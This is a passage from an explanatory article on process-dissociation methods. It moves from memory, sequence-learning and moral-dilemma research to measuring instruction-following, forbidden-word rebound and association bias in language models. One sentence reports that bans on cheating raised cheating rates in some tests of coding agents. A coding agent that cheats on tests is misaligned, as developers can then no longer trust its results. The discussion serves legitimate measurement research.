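| C = 0.6, A = 0.6 | C = 0.4, A = 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| C = 0.9, A = 0.1 | C = 0.1, A = 0.9 | −0.16 | 0.82 |

C and A are perfectly correlated in the top two rows, yet the bias is 0.32 in one and 0.02 in the other. Bias depends on the covariance, which is small when items differ little, even if the two influences are strongly correlated. *In defense of functional independence* claims that even extremely high correlations across items are likely to have trivial effects, which is true when the items are very similar. But Pratte and Rouder (2011) describe the variation across both people and items in recognition memory as substantial.

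If an instruction works least well on the items where the habit is strongest, as in the bottom row, pooling makes the habit look stronger than it is.

For memory, the evidence suggests a positive correlation between recollection and familiarity across items. Moran and Goshen-Gottstein reanalysed two recognition experiments in which each participant judged 128 studied and 128 new words. They compared statistical models with and without a correlation between the two processes. Allowing a correlation (and letting familiarity vary more for studied words than for new ones) improved the fit to individual participants' data, and the estimated correlation across items was positive. They caution that recognition may not involve the same processes as word-stem completion.

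### The hierarchical model

Estimating C and A separately for each person and item would avoid the averaging problem, but it would require testing the same person on the same item many times. A person who has completed REA__ once will remember doing so the next time, so in most memory experiments each participant responds to each item only once.

Rouder, Lu and colleagues (2008), in *A hierarchical process-dissociation model*, proposed a statistical way around this problem. Their model applies the inclusion and exclusion equations to each combination of person and item, giving each combination its own C and A. One response cannot determine two probabilities, so the model also uses the rest of the data. For C, it starts from a general level, adds adjustments for the person and the item, and converts the sum into a probability. It does the same for A. If someone recollects other words well,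 and other people easily recollect REASON, the model estimates a high C for that person with that word.

The model also assumes that the adjustments follow a bell-shaped distribution and estimates how widely they vary. Since words that are easy to recollect can also have a high A in this model, differences between words no longer distort the average as they do in pooled data. A larger experiment would not solve the problem with pooling. Morey and colleagues (2008) show, for confidence ratings in recognition memory, that aggregation distorts estimates even as the amount of data grows without limit.

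The 2008 analysis by Rouder and colleagues partly supports each side of the dispute. Balota reports that they, like Jacoby and Shrout, concluded that correlations in combined data are a poor test of the procedure. Moran and Goshen-Gottstein cite the same study as evidence that the two influences depend on each other across items in word-stem completion. This dependence makes ordinary pooled estimates unreliable.

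However, the hierarchical model still assumes that the influences are independent for a given participant and item. It also adds assumptions about how participants and items vary, and it may fit noise if those differences don't exist. Smith and Batchelder (2008) therefore recommend testing for differences between participants and between items before fitting such a model. Their tests check whether response counts vary more than they would by chance if all participants or all items were alike.

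### Repeated sampling from a language model

An experimenter can ask a language model the same question a thousand times in each condition. If every run starts a new conversation, with no stored notes from earlier ones, the model processes the same prompt with the same parameters each time, and nothing it wrote in one run affects the next. Moran and Goshen-Gottstein note that psychologists who study perception already repeat measurements this way, but that memory researchers cannot.

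The experimenter can then calculate C and A for each question and average them. In the example where pooling gave an A of 0.18, the inclusion and exclusion rates for one kind of item were 0.99 and 0.09, which give an A of 0.09/0.10 = 0.90. For the other kind they were 0.19 and 0.09, which give 0.09/0.90 = 0.10. The average is 0.50, the correct value, and calculating it requires no assumptions about how items vary. Researchers who ask each question only once, or who publish only one pooled rate per condition, lose this advantage.

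Repetition also makes A more precise, which is hard to do with people. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* tested how well the equations recover known values from simulated association-test data. The correlation between true and recovered values was about 0.8 for control but below 0.5 for the automatic estimates. A is still undefined for questions on which a language model always follows the instruction. If those questions are left out, the average describes only questions on which the model sometimes fails to follow the instruction.

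The method works only if the model's answers vary. Language models normally choose each piece of text at random, using probabilities calculated from the text so far. Developers can reduce this randomness until the model gives nearly the same answer every time. The inclusion and exclusion rates for each question are then either 0 or 1. If the response appears in the inclusion condition but not the exclusion condition, C is 1, and even a thousand repetitions provide no information about the disposition.

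Sampling each question separately does not remove dependence within a question. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question open in a joking tone. In those answers the model tends to mention goblins and ignore the ban on them (A = 0.9, C = 0.1), while in the serious half it tends to do neither (A = 0.1, C = 0.9). The arithmetic is the same as in the bottom row of the earlier table, with runs in place of items, and the estimate of A is 0.82 instead of 0.50. The estimate would be too low if the model tended to recall the ban only when it was about to mention a goblin. An experimenter could remove this source of dependence by fixing the opening words and sampling only the rest of the answer, but dependence could still arise later in the text.

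More samples make the estimates of the two rates more precise but don't narrow the range of values A could take. The range is widest for models that follow instructions well. With an inclusion rate of 0.96 and an exclusion rate of 0.06, assuming independence gives A = 0.60, but without that assumption A could be anything from 0.06 to 0.96.

Answers given with no instruction about creatures could narrow it, because the rate of goblins in them measures A directly. The experimenter can then solve the bias formula for the covariance:

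s = (rate with no instruction − estimated A) × (1 − C)

In the original worked example, C was 0.50 and the estimated A was 0.60. If goblins appear in 70% of answers with no instruction, then s = 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, and the standard formula has underestimated the disposition. This calculation requires the disposition to be equally strong with and without the instruction. If a ban on goblins itself changes that strength, s will include the change too.

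## When telling subjects not to respond changes the tendency itself

The invariance assumption requires that people try as hard to avoid a response as to produce it, and that the instruction leave the habit's strength unchanged. The violations found in experiments on people mostly involve control, which tends to be weaker under exclusion. In language models, a change in the habit is the bigger concern, because telling a model not to mention goblins puts the word "goblin" into the prompt.

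### Effort in the word-stem test

Someone who has to complete REA__ with a word that wasn't on the list has little reason to search their memory and can just write REACT. De Houwer (1997), in *Differences in Intentional Retrieval During Inclusion and Exclusion Tasks*, checked whether people skip the search. After each stem, participants reported whether they had recalled a studied word while completing it, and De Houwer timed their answers.

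In one experiment, the instructions described the exclusion task as a test of creativity. Participants recalled almost twice as many studied words on inclusion trials as on exclusion trials. They also took longer on inclusion trials, which suggests that they were trying harder to remember. In another experiment, the instructions stressed that recalling old words was just as important on exclusion trials. The recall rates then did not differ significantly, but people still took longer on inclusion trials, even though exclusion ought to be slower because a person who recalls a studied word has to find a second word. De Houwer concluded that people still tried harder to remember when they were allowed to use what they remembered.

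Experiments on recognition memory have contradicted the assumption that recollection and familiarity each stay the same across the two tests. In one experiment, people studied common and rare words, and the results for the common words did not fit with constant familiarity. In another, people could easily remember the words but had trouble telling where they had come from. The equations then gave a very low estimate of recollection and a substantial estimate of familiarity, which conflicted with constant recollection. A defender of the procedure could reply that this second result is partly a matter of definition, since the equations treat a word remembered without its source as merely familiar.

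### Sequence learning

Two response rates can't reveal a violation, because two unknowns are enough to fit them. Testing for one requires extra conditions, which Barth added in *Measuring Implicit and Explicit Sequence Learning* (2019), a doctoral thesis based on work with Christoph Stahl and Hilde Haider. In the task, squares lit up at six positions on a screen and participants pressed the matching keys. In the main version, the positions followed a hidden six-step order 60% of the time and were otherwise random. Participants became faster at the regular steps, which happens in such tasks even when people can't describe the order. Afterwards they chose their own key presses, trying to reproduce the order in the inclusion test and avoid it in the exclusion test. C estimates the knowledge they could use at will, and A estimates the knowledge that influenced them whether or not they intended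 it to.

The first of three experiments had 147 participants, and after the training Barth told most of them one or two of the regular steps. The more steps they knew, the more regular steps they produced under inclusion. Under exclusion, the overall rate did not change significantly, although knowing which steps to avoid should have lowered it. Practice helped somewhat. In the first test block, people who had practised avoiding a particular step produced it less often than chance, while people who had only heard about it did not.

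One explanation, which Barth takes from the psychologists Wilkinson and Shanks, is that people under exclusion tap out simple runs such as 1-2-3-4. This lets them depart easily from the learned order without using what they know about it.

The second experiment, with 121 people, allowed a direct test of invariance. After training, half the participants were told about one regular step. Barth then compared two statistical models of the results. One forced C and A to be the same under both instructions. The other let both differ, which required two further assumptions. The first was that people had no controllable knowledge of steps they hadn't been told about, and the second was that being told about a step did not change their automatic knowledge. The second model fitted better by 598 points, on a scale where a difference of 10 counts as strong evidence.

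In that model, C was higher under inclusion than under exclusion, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.08 to 0.54. A was also higher, but only by 0.01 to 0.03. When Barth dropped the assumption about untold steps, the difference in A disappeared but the difference in C remained. The size of the difference in C is uncertain because the interval is so wide, but Barth found a violation in the same process in all three experiments, the last of which used more complex sequences.

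Barth's method followed that of Klauer, Dittrich and colleagues (2015). *The invariance assumption in process-dissociation models* examined three other experimental paradigms and, according to Barth, also found that the controlled process was not invariant. The invariance assumption therefore fails outside key-press tasks too. In Barth's data at least, the automatic influence hardly changed.

### How a violation distorts C and A

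Write A₁ for the strength of the disposition under inclusion and A₂ for its strength under exclusion, and suppose that control is the same in both. Then

inclusion rate = C + A₁(1 − C)

exclusion rate = A₂(1 − C)

Subtraction no longer removes the disposition completely. The standard formulas give

estimated C = C + (A₁ − A₂)(1 − C)

estimated A = A₂ / (1 − (A₁ − A₂))

Suppose the instruction's control (C) is 0.50 and a ban weakens the disposition (A) from 0.60 to 0.40. The inclusion rate is 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.80, and the exclusion rate is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. The estimate of C is 0.60, which is too high because it counts the drop in the disposition as control. The estimate of A is 0.20/0.40 = 0.50, which matches neither true value. The table also shows the opposite case, in which a ban strengthens the disposition, and a case like the human results, in which control weakens.

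| Invented case | Inclusion rate | Exclusion rate | Estimated C | Estimated A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0.50 and A = 0.60 in both conditions | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| A falls to 0.40 under exclusion | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| A rises to 0.80 under exclusion | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| C falls to 0.33 under exclusion | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The bottom two rows are identical because a subject whose habit grows stronger under a ban produces the same rates as one who applies less control. The equations give the same wrong answer for both. In the word-stem and sequence experiments, weak effort under exclusion would therefore have made automatic influences look stronger than they were.

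When only the disposition changes, the estimate of A stays between its two true values, however strong control is. The estimate of C is not bounded in this way. If an instruction never determines the response (C = 0) but lowers the disposition from 0.60 to 0.30, the equations give an estimate of 0.30 for C.

If a ban changes the tendency itself, it can mislead a developer about what the model will do without the ban. In the last example, the estimate of A would be 0.43, so a developer would expect goblins in 43% of answers once the ban was gone, when the real figure is 60%. The change hardly matters for output under the ban, since the ban makes goblins less likely either way.

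A run with no instruction can expose some violations of invariance. If invariance holds, the exclusion rate is A(1 − C), which can't be higher than A, the rate without any instruction. So if a ban raises the rate above A, either it strengthened the disposition or the model misread it. Prohibitions on cheating have raised the rate of cheating in some tests of coding agents. But a ban can also strengthen the disposition while lowering the rate. In the third row of the table, the ban cuts the response from 60% to 40% even though the disposition has grown by a third.

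### Forbidden words in a prompt

In 1987, Daniel Wegner and colleagues found that when people are told not to think about a white bear, trying to obey can make the thought more accessible. The usual explanation is that people have to keep the bear in mind to check that they aren't thinking about it.

A language model might show something similar simply because a word that has just appeared in the text often becomes more likely to appear again. But in GPT-2 Small, an early model, researchers have found an attention head (a component that determines which earlier words affect the next prediction) that makes the model less likely to repeat certain words.

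Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, built a set of 5,000 prompts called ReboundBench to test whether forbidding a word makes a model less or more likely to produce it. Each prompt names a topic, forbids a word and then adds distracting text of up to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). For example, a prompt asks for a text about farm animals, forbids any mention of sheep, and continues with a sentence about cows and pigs. Some distractors are about the topic, some are grammatical filler with little content, and some repeat the surrounding text. They tested nine open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, and measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next.

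Most of the models showed what the researchers call ironic rebound. It was strongest with distractors about the topic and weakest with repetition. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed little rebound or the reverse.

The result depends on how rebound is defined. Mann and colleagues compared the probability of the forbidden word at each distractor length with its average probability after the longest distractors, assuming the ban has mostly worn off by then. A positive difference means that "sheep" was more likely soon after the ban than hundreds of words later. The same difference could appear without a ban, for example after "My neighbour keeps sheep", because models often repeat recent words. The measure also averages zero at the longest distractors by definition. In every model except GPT-OSS-20B, rebound fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the distractor lengths,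 which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' summary that longer distractors intensify it.

The difference between kinds of distractor is ambiguous for a similar reason. After a sentence about cows and pigs, "sheep" is a likely word whether or not anyone has forbidden it. The researchers included neutral prompts without the ban, but those prompts also omit the forbidden word. A prompt that mentions sheep without forbidding the word would separate the effect of mentioning it from the effect of banning it.

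Several of the nine models, such as GPT-2 Small, also had no training in following instructions. For them, "Do not mention sheep" is a sentence about sheep rather than an instruction, so there is little control to estimate. Lack of training can't explain all the results, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions, also showed rebound. Mann and colleagues disabled that model's attention heads one at a time and found that 15 to 20 of more than 1,000 accounted for at least 80% of the effect. Heads in the early layers tended to make the forbidden word less likely, and some in the middle layers made it more likely. A ban could therefore push the output both ways, though the heads that amplify the word may be reacting to its presence in the prompt and not to the prohibition.

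These results concern only the probability of a single next word. The models did not write whole answers, so the experiment provides no exclusion rate for the equations.

### Concepts in a model's activations

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, examined both the models' internals and their written answers. They used 17 concepts and 136 contexts, mostly with Llama-3.1-8B. In a typical prompt, they asked the model to describe an arctic environment. One version added an instruction to include a white bear, another an instruction not to mention one, a third did not refer to bears, and a fourth banned something unrelated, such as flowers.

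The researchers trained linear probes to see whether the model was representing the concept. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text, and estimates whether a given concept is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows probe scores from the model's twelfth layer at words associated with the concept, alongside two measures of the written answers.

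| Prompt | Probe score | Answers that name the concept | Similarity of answers to the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the concept | 0.90 | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Do not mention the concept | 0.83 | 0% | 0.284 |
| No reference to the concept | 0.14 | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Do not mention something unrelated | – | 12.3% | 0.299 |

The concept was easiest to recover when the prompt included a request for it, slightly harder when the prompt included a ban on it, and much harder when the prompt left it out. Two other models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT, showed the same order when the ban used a description of the concept instead of its name. In a few measurements, mostly in early layers, the forbidden concept scored higher than the requested one. Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge that this was not consistent enough to be a full white-bear effect, which would require a ban to activate a concept more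 than an ordinary mention does.

These scores are unsurprising, because a prompt that says "white bear" puts the concept the probe detects into the input. Descriptive bans only partly solve this problem, since a phrase such as "large white mammal living in arctic regions" still identifies the concept. A model also has to represent the bear in some form to avoid mentioning it. A high score could therefore just as easily reflect the control that C measures as a stronger disposition, and the researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

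The answers would be stronger evidence, but the 0% rate is not a real exclusion rate, because Ramnauth and Scassellati removed answers that broke the ban. They wanted to study cases where suppression had worked, so they kept 375 of 408 answers. If all 33 removed answers named the forbidden concept, the true rate was 8.1%, not far below the 10.0% for prompts that did not mention the concept.

The researchers did not apply the process dissociation equations, but their figures allow a rough calculation. With an inclusion rate of 0.483 and an exclusion rate of 0.081, C is 0.40 and A is 0.081/0.598 = 0.14. If no answer broke the ban, C is 0.48 and A is zero. The rate without any reference to the concept, 0.10, lies between these two values of A. The answers therefore give no sign that the ban raised the output, and they are too imprecise to show whether it changed the underlying tendency. The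 model always chose the most probable next token, so the rates also pool different prompts, which introduces the averaging problem.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also argue that forbidden concepts leak into answers indirectly. For example, a model told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. On average, answers under a ban were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept, by 0.012, than answers to prompts that left it out. But answers under a ban on something unrelated were closer still. That comparison is also flawed, because the answers under the unrelated ban included some that named the concept, while the researchers had removed such answers from the other group. The leak may be real, but any prohibition might produce a difference this small.

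### Matching the two prompts

The simplest remedy is to name the same concept in both conditions, the same number of times and in the same place. Using OpenAI's instruction to be playful for inclusion and its Codex ban for exclusion would name goblins only in the exclusion prompt. "Mention a goblin in your answer" and "Do not mention a goblin in your answer" are much better matched.

Suppose that C is 0.50, that a model mentions goblins unprompted in 20% of answers, and that naming them in the prompt raises this tendency to 30%. With the unmatched prompts, the inclusion rate is 0.60 and the exclusion rate is 0.15, which gives incorrect estimates of C = 0.45 and A = 0.27. With the matched prompts, the inclusion rate rises to 0.65 and the exclusion rate stays at 0.15. The estimates are then C = 0.50 and A = 0.30, which are correct for a model that has just read the word "goblin". In ordinary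 use the tendency is only 0.20, so the experimenter still needs a run with no instruction to measure it.

A further run could mention goblins without asking for them or forbidding them. The difference between this run and the one with no instruction measures the effect of the mention alone. If the rate in the mention-only run also equals the estimate of A from the matched prompts, invariance becomes more plausible. If it doesn't, the ban may have changed the disposition, but a lack of independence could produce the same mismatch. Neither Mann and colleagues nor Ramnauth and Scassellati report such a condition.

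Even when the two prompts have matched wording, the word "not" could change how strongly the model reacts to "goblin". Avoiding prohibitions is one way around this. Mann and colleagues suggest replacing them with positive instructions to focus on something else, though they did not test the idea. An experimenter could list goblins and badgers in both prompts, tell the model to use the first animal in one prompt and the second in the other, and swap the order in half the runs. But this measures control over a choice between two animals, whereas a developer who relies on a ban, as OpenAI did in Codex, wants to know how well the ban works.

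Experimenters can also keep the material the same and change only the rule for answering. In *Evidence of automatic processing in sequence learning using process-dissociation*, Mong, McCabe and Clegg (2012) trained 46 students on two sequences, one after the other, then had them enter sequences on the keys and judge whether each was old. Under inclusion, a sequence from either half of the training counted as old, but under exclusion only a sequence from one of the halves did. Everyone had to enter the same sequences, so nobody could satisfy the exclusion rule by tapping out simple runs. This removes one source of unequal effort, but Mong and colleagues did not test whether effort was equal. Hay's habit experiments did not change the instruction at all.

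Barth recommends measuring a separate baseline for each instruction. In an earlier experiment in the thesis, one group trained on random positions, so they had no sequence to learn, yet they produced "correct" steps at a rate of 25.1% under inclusion and 22.8% under exclusion. Under the standard equations, this difference would count as control. It arose at least partly because people avoid jumping straight back to the previous position, and do so more under one instruction than the other. When Barth used the two rates as baselines for a group that had seen some positions more often than others, the apparent control disappeared (C = 0.001) and a small automatic effect remained (A = 0.047).

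This remedy needs adapting for language models. Barth's control group did not know a sequence to use or suppress, but a version of ChatGPT from before the goblin rewards would still mention a goblin when a prompt asked for one. Its inclusion and exclusion rates would partly reflect control, so they could not serve as baselines. A closer equivalent is to give the same model matched instructions about an unrelated concept and count its mentions of goblins under those instructions as well. If a ban on flowers changes how often the model mentions goblins as much as a ban on goblins does, the change does not come from naming goblins in the instruction.

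## Moral dilemmas and association tests, where refusal and guessing add a third influence

The equations for C and A include only two influences, but there is often a third. A person who has forgotten a word may guess that it was on the list, and a language model may refuse to answer. If researchers leave out the third influence, they wrongly attribute its effects to C, A or both. Two response rates are too few to estimate three influences, so researchers need to collect more rates.

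### Adding a guessing rate

Buchner, Erdfelder and Vaterrodt-Plünnecke (1995), in *Toward Unbiased Measurement of Conscious and Unconscious Memory Processes*, extended Jacoby's equations to include guessing. In their model, people guess only when they neither recollect a word nor find it familiar. They may guess more freely under one instruction than the other, so the model has two guessing rates, Gᵢ for inclusion and Gₑ for exclusion:

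inclusion rate = C + (1 − C)[A + (1 − A)Gᵢ]

exclusion rate = (1 − C)[A + (1 − A)Gₑ]

New words, which did not appear in the study phase, supply the other two equations. Nobody can recollect them, and the model assumes that they never seem familiar, so any "old" answer must be a guess:

inclusion rate for new words = Gᵢ

exclusion rate for new words = Gₑ

Four rates now determine four unknowns. If both guessing rates are zero, the first two equations turn back into Jacoby's.

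A study of surgical patients shows what can happen when researchers ignore guessing. For *Analysis of Memory Formation during General Anesthesia*, researchers in Berlin played words through headphones to patients under anaesthesia, repeating each word 40 times. Within a day of the operation, 119 patients completed word stems. In the inclusion test they produced 15% of the words they had been exposed to and 16% of words that nobody had played. In the exclusion test both figures were 10%. The patients evidently remembered nothing, yet the original equations give

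C = 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05

A = 0.10/(1 − 0.05) = 0.11

The original formulas gave estimates of control (C) and automatic memory (A) that were both significantly above zero, which would mean that the patients had conscious and unconscious memories of their operations. The extended equations put both at 0.00. When C and A are zero, the two response rates are the guessing rates. In the original formulas, the difference between the guessing rates then appears as control, and most of what remains appears as automatic memory.

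The error is also noticeable when people do remember something. *The nature of memory processes underlying recognition judgments* (Buchner, Erdfelder and colleagues, 1997) gives response counts for words that participants had read earlier. Participants called 52% of these words old under inclusion and 19.5% under exclusion, compared with 16% and 6% of new words. From these counts, the original formulas give C = 0.33 and A = 0.29, and the extended formulas give C = 0.27 and A = 0.22.

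Yonelinas and Jacoby (1996), in *Response Bias and the Process-Dissociation Procedure*, accept that the original equations handled guessing badly but reject this correction. In their view, people call a new word old because it feels familiar enough, not because they are guessing blindly. Every word feels familiar to some degree, studied words more so on average, and people answer "old" when the feeling passes a cutoff, which can be strict or lenient. They tested the two accounts with confidence ratings, counting only confident answers for a strict cutoff and including hesitant ones for a lenient cutoff. With strict cutoffs in both tests, all the methods estimated C at 0.38. They then combined lenient inclusion answers with strict exclusion answers, which should not change the estimate if a method corrects for guessing. The estimate rose to 0.69 with the original equations and 0.61 with the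 extended ones, but stayed at 0.38 with their own model.

Erdfelder and Buchner dispute this in *Process dissociation measurement models*. Their version of the extended model for confidence ratings fits such data perfectly. They also found that the cutoff model failed to fit at least two of the three experiments in the series that Yonelinas and Jacoby drew on. The safest course is to design experiments so that guessing rates hardly differ between the conditions, as Yonelinas and Jacoby recommend.

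In the goblin case, the new words would correspond to answers from a version of ChatGPT that predates the goblin rewards and was given no instruction about creatures. Most goblins in those answers would appear because the question called for them, so the frequency of goblins would serve as the guessing rate.

### Separating two moral inclinations

In a typical moral dilemma, a person can harm someone to prevent greater harm to others. Psychologists call the tendency to choose the best overall outcome "utilitarian" and the tendency to reject harmful acts regardless of outcome "deontological". The traditional measure is the percentage of people who accept the harm, which treats the two tendencies as opposite ends of one scale. But someone who accepts the harm may care a great deal about outcomes, or may have few qualms about hurting people.

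Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, used process dissociation to estimate the two inclinations separately. They changed the dilemmas and kept the question the same. In one dilemma, reproduced by Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020) in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, a mother carrying a child falls in front of your car, and you can avoid them only by swerving into an old lady. This version is incongruent because swerving has the better outcome but breaks the rule against harm. In the congruent version, a group of children stands in the old lady's place, so both inclinations oppose swerving.

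Write U for the utilitarian inclination and D for the deontological one. Then

rate of rejecting harm, congruent = U + D(1 − U)

rate of rejecting harm, incongruent = D(1 − U)

These are the inclusion and exclusion equations with U in place of C and D in place of A. If someone rejects the harm in 80% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones, U is 0.30 and D is 0.50/0.70 = 0.71.

The equations assume that concern for outcomes decides the answer whenever the two inclinations disagree. If the rule against harm decided it instead, D would equal the incongruent rate, 0.50, and U would be 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. The same answers would then imply that the person cares more about outcomes than about the rule. Both versions fit the two rates perfectly, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

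As evidence of selective influence, Conway and Gawronski found that giving participants a second mental task lowered U but not D, while encouraging empathy raised D but not U. Across participants, the two estimates correlated weakly in one of their studies (r = 0.28) and not significantly in the other two. Ludwig and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis of 40 studies that found an average correlation of 0.10. Correlations across people are a poor test of independence, as the memory dispute showed, but a strong correlation would have raised doubts about the method.

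Ludwig and colleagues also found effects that the traditional measure had missed. D was higher and U lower when the harm was a means to the good outcome rather than a side effect, and also when the person in the dilemma caused the harm directly. What D measures is less certain. Some studies link it to an emotional aversion to harm, and others suggest that it also includes deliberate reasoning about moral rules.

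### A general preference for inaction

Rejecting the harm in these dilemmas always means doing nothing. A person who never acts therefore rejects it in every dilemma and gets U = 0 and D = 1, the same scores as someone with an absolute rule against harm.

In *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017), Gawronski and colleagues introduced the CNI model to separate the two. Its three parameters are sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for inaction. (The C stands for consequences and is unrelated to the control estimate.) In the model's fixed order, consequences decide some answers, the norm decides some of the rest, and the general preference decides whatever is left.

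Estimating three parameters requires more kinds of dilemma. Acting has the better consequences in half of them, and inaction in the other half. Within each half, a norm sometimes forbids the act and sometimes requires it. In one dilemma, for instance, a surgeon must decide whether to kill a patient to give his organs to others, and in its counterpart the decision is whether to stop another surgeon from doing so.

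Suppose consequences determine 50% of answers, the norm determines 40% of the rest, and people choose inaction in 60% of the remaining cases. The general preference then determines 30% of all answers, 18% as inaction and 12% as action.

| What the norm says | Better consequences | What can lead to action | Rate of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids the act | Action | Consequences or general preference | 0.62 |
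| Forbids the act | Inaction | General preference | 0.12 |
| Requires the act | Action | Consequences, norm or general preference | 0.82 |
| Requires the act | Inaction | Norm or general preference | 0.32 |

Process dissociation uses only the top two rows. People reject the harm in 38% of the incongruent dilemmas and 88% of the congruent ones, which gives U = 0.50 and D = 0.38/0.50 = 0.76. U is correct, but D is nearly twice the norm sensitivity of 0.40. D equals 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60, which is norm sensitivity plus the preference for inaction when the norm doesn't decide. A treatment that only made people more reluctant to act would therefore seem to make them more deontological.

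### Criticisms of the CNI model

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, argue that a bias against action is part of deontological judgment rather than a third influence. Many deontological rules, such as "first, do no harm", prohibit actions and rarely cover omissions. If people let five patients die because they won't kill one, their reluctance to act explains the deontological answer, so subtracting it removes part of what researchers want to measure.

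Baron and Goodwin also doubt that anyone can reverse action and inaction while keeping everything else equal. The norm against killing a patient is much stronger than any norm requiring a surgeon to stop a colleague from doing so. Stopping a colleague also has other consequences, such as retaliation or damage to the hospital's lines of authority. Participants may not even agree with the researchers on the norm. In one dilemma, paying a ransom would save a journalist but help guerrillas to kill many more people, and the model treats paying as following the norm. Someone who refuses because they think it wrong to pay kidnappers is following a norm, but the model counts the answer as evidence against norm sensitivity. When they asked people to judge the norms and consequences, Baron and Goodwin found that such disagreements affected the model's results.

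Gawronski and colleagues have replied that traditional dilemmas confound several influences and are often unrealistic, and that their model addresses both problems. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng describe the model's dilemmas as plausible and based on real events. Separating the influences could matter when studying psychopathy, for example. In the keynote *Consequences, Norms, and Generalized Inaction in Moral Dilemmas*, Gawronski attributes the answers of people high in psychopathy partly to a greater willingness to act, which the traditional measure would count as concern for the greater good.

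The disagreement about whether inaction is deontological is partly about definitions. Anyone who prefers Baron and Goodwin's definition can combine the norm and inaction estimates to recover D, as in the example. The objection about unequal norms is harder to answer because it implies that the estimates could be wrong. The model uses one value of norm sensitivity for all four kinds of dilemma, so if prohibitions affect people more than duties do, the difference will look like a preference for inaction.

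In *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2023) tested invariance, the assumption that the model's parameters are the same in every kind of dilemma. They let participants skip a dilemma, which provided enough extra response rates to estimate the parameters without that assumption. They found violations in their experiments, as earlier work had for other process dissociation models. Their later paper, *Norm conflicts and morality* (2026), proposes a successor model that allows for such violations and for people who feel torn between the two moral views.

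In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, a response to Gawronski and colleagues, Baron and Goodwin (2021) add that the design needs many "perverse" answers, where the person does the opposite of what norms and consequences both favour. In the table these are the 12% who act when both oppose action and the 18% who do nothing when both favour it. The preference for inaction is 0.18/(0.12 + 0.18) = 0.60. A capable language model might well give no perverse answers, and the formula would then divide zero by zero, as the formula for A does when control is perfect.

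### An association test on three language models

Refusal is easier to deal with than guessing because researchers can tell a refusal from a choice between two options, but can't tell a lucky guess from a remembered word. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, June 2026) uses this fact in adapting the Implicit Association Test for Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. In the original test, people sort words under pairings that match or contradict a stereotype.

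On each trial, the model had to assign a word to one of two pairings and answer only "A" or "B". In congruent blocks, the pairings might be Male + Career and Female + Family. Incongruent blocks swapped the genders. A word such as "salary" (an invented example) belongs with Career in both, but in the incongruent block a model that associates salaries with men might choose Male + Family. The test used 80 words about gender and careers and 80 about gender and science. Each model classified every word once in each kind of block, which made 960 trials across all the models.

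The analysis first estimated how often a model gave a valid "A" or "B", counting refusals and badly formatted answers as failures. It then used only the valid answers to compare how often the model followed the sorting rule in the two kinds of block. Both stages allowed for differences between words.

Claude and Gemini gave valid answers on at least 98.8% of trials in every condition. GPT-5 did so on 75 of 80 trials (93.8%) in each condition, although its fitted rates are 98.1% to 98.6%. The fitted rates are probably higher because they describe a typical word, while a few words cause most of the failures. By a rough calculation, averaging over the estimated differences between words lowers the fitted rate to about 93%. The rate of valid answers did not differ noticeably between congruent and incongruent blocks for any model.

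The table shows how much more often each model followed the rule in congruent blocks.

| Model | Gender and careers (95% interval) | Gender and science (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.086 (0.026 to 0.173) | 0.020 (0.003 to 0.057) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.017 (0.002 to 0.049) | 0.002 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
| GPT-5 | 0.004 (−0.003 to 0.017) | 0.001 (−0.003 to 0.007) |

Claude's difference of 0.086 for careers is unlikely to be an accident of the word list, because it fell to about 0.004 when Cohen and Kincaid shuffled the block labels. But the interval is still wide, and the difference amounts to only about seven words out of 80.

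Cohen and Kincaid did not use the process dissociation equations, but the equations clarify what this difference measures. Let C be the probability that the sorting rule determines the answer, and A the probability that the model otherwise picks the pairing with the stereotypical gender. With no gender association, A is 0.50. The rate of correct answers is C + A(1 − C) in congruent blocks and C + (1 − A)(1 − C) in incongruent ones, so

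difference = (1 − C)(2A − 1)

A small difference can therefore come from a weak association or strong control. The difference is 0.008 when C is 0.99 and the association is strong (A = 0.90), but also when C is 0.90 and there is almost no association (A = 0.54). GPT-5's result fits either description, and Cohen and Kincaid caution that finding no difference does not prove a model neutral. Claude's difference of 0.086 is more informative. Since 2A − 1 cannot exceed 1, the rule failed to determine at least 8.6% of Claude's answers about careers. Estimating C and A themselves would require the separate rates of correct answers in the two blocks, which the paper does not report.

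The same equations show why refusals need their own stage. Suppose a model sorts every word correctly when it answers but gives no valid answer on 6.25% of trials, as GPT-5 did. If a researcher counts those trials as errors, C is 0.875 and A is 0.0625/0.125 = 0.50, so a model with perfect control would appear to fail to apply the rule on one trial in eight.

Analysing only valid answers prevents this mistake but can make a model look less biased than it is if the model refuses mainly on the words with the strongest gender associations. Cohen and Kincaid found that some words led to invalid answers much more often than others. An experimenter could check for this problem by testing how the model responds to the refused words in a less sensitive task.

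### Moral models and language models' own answers

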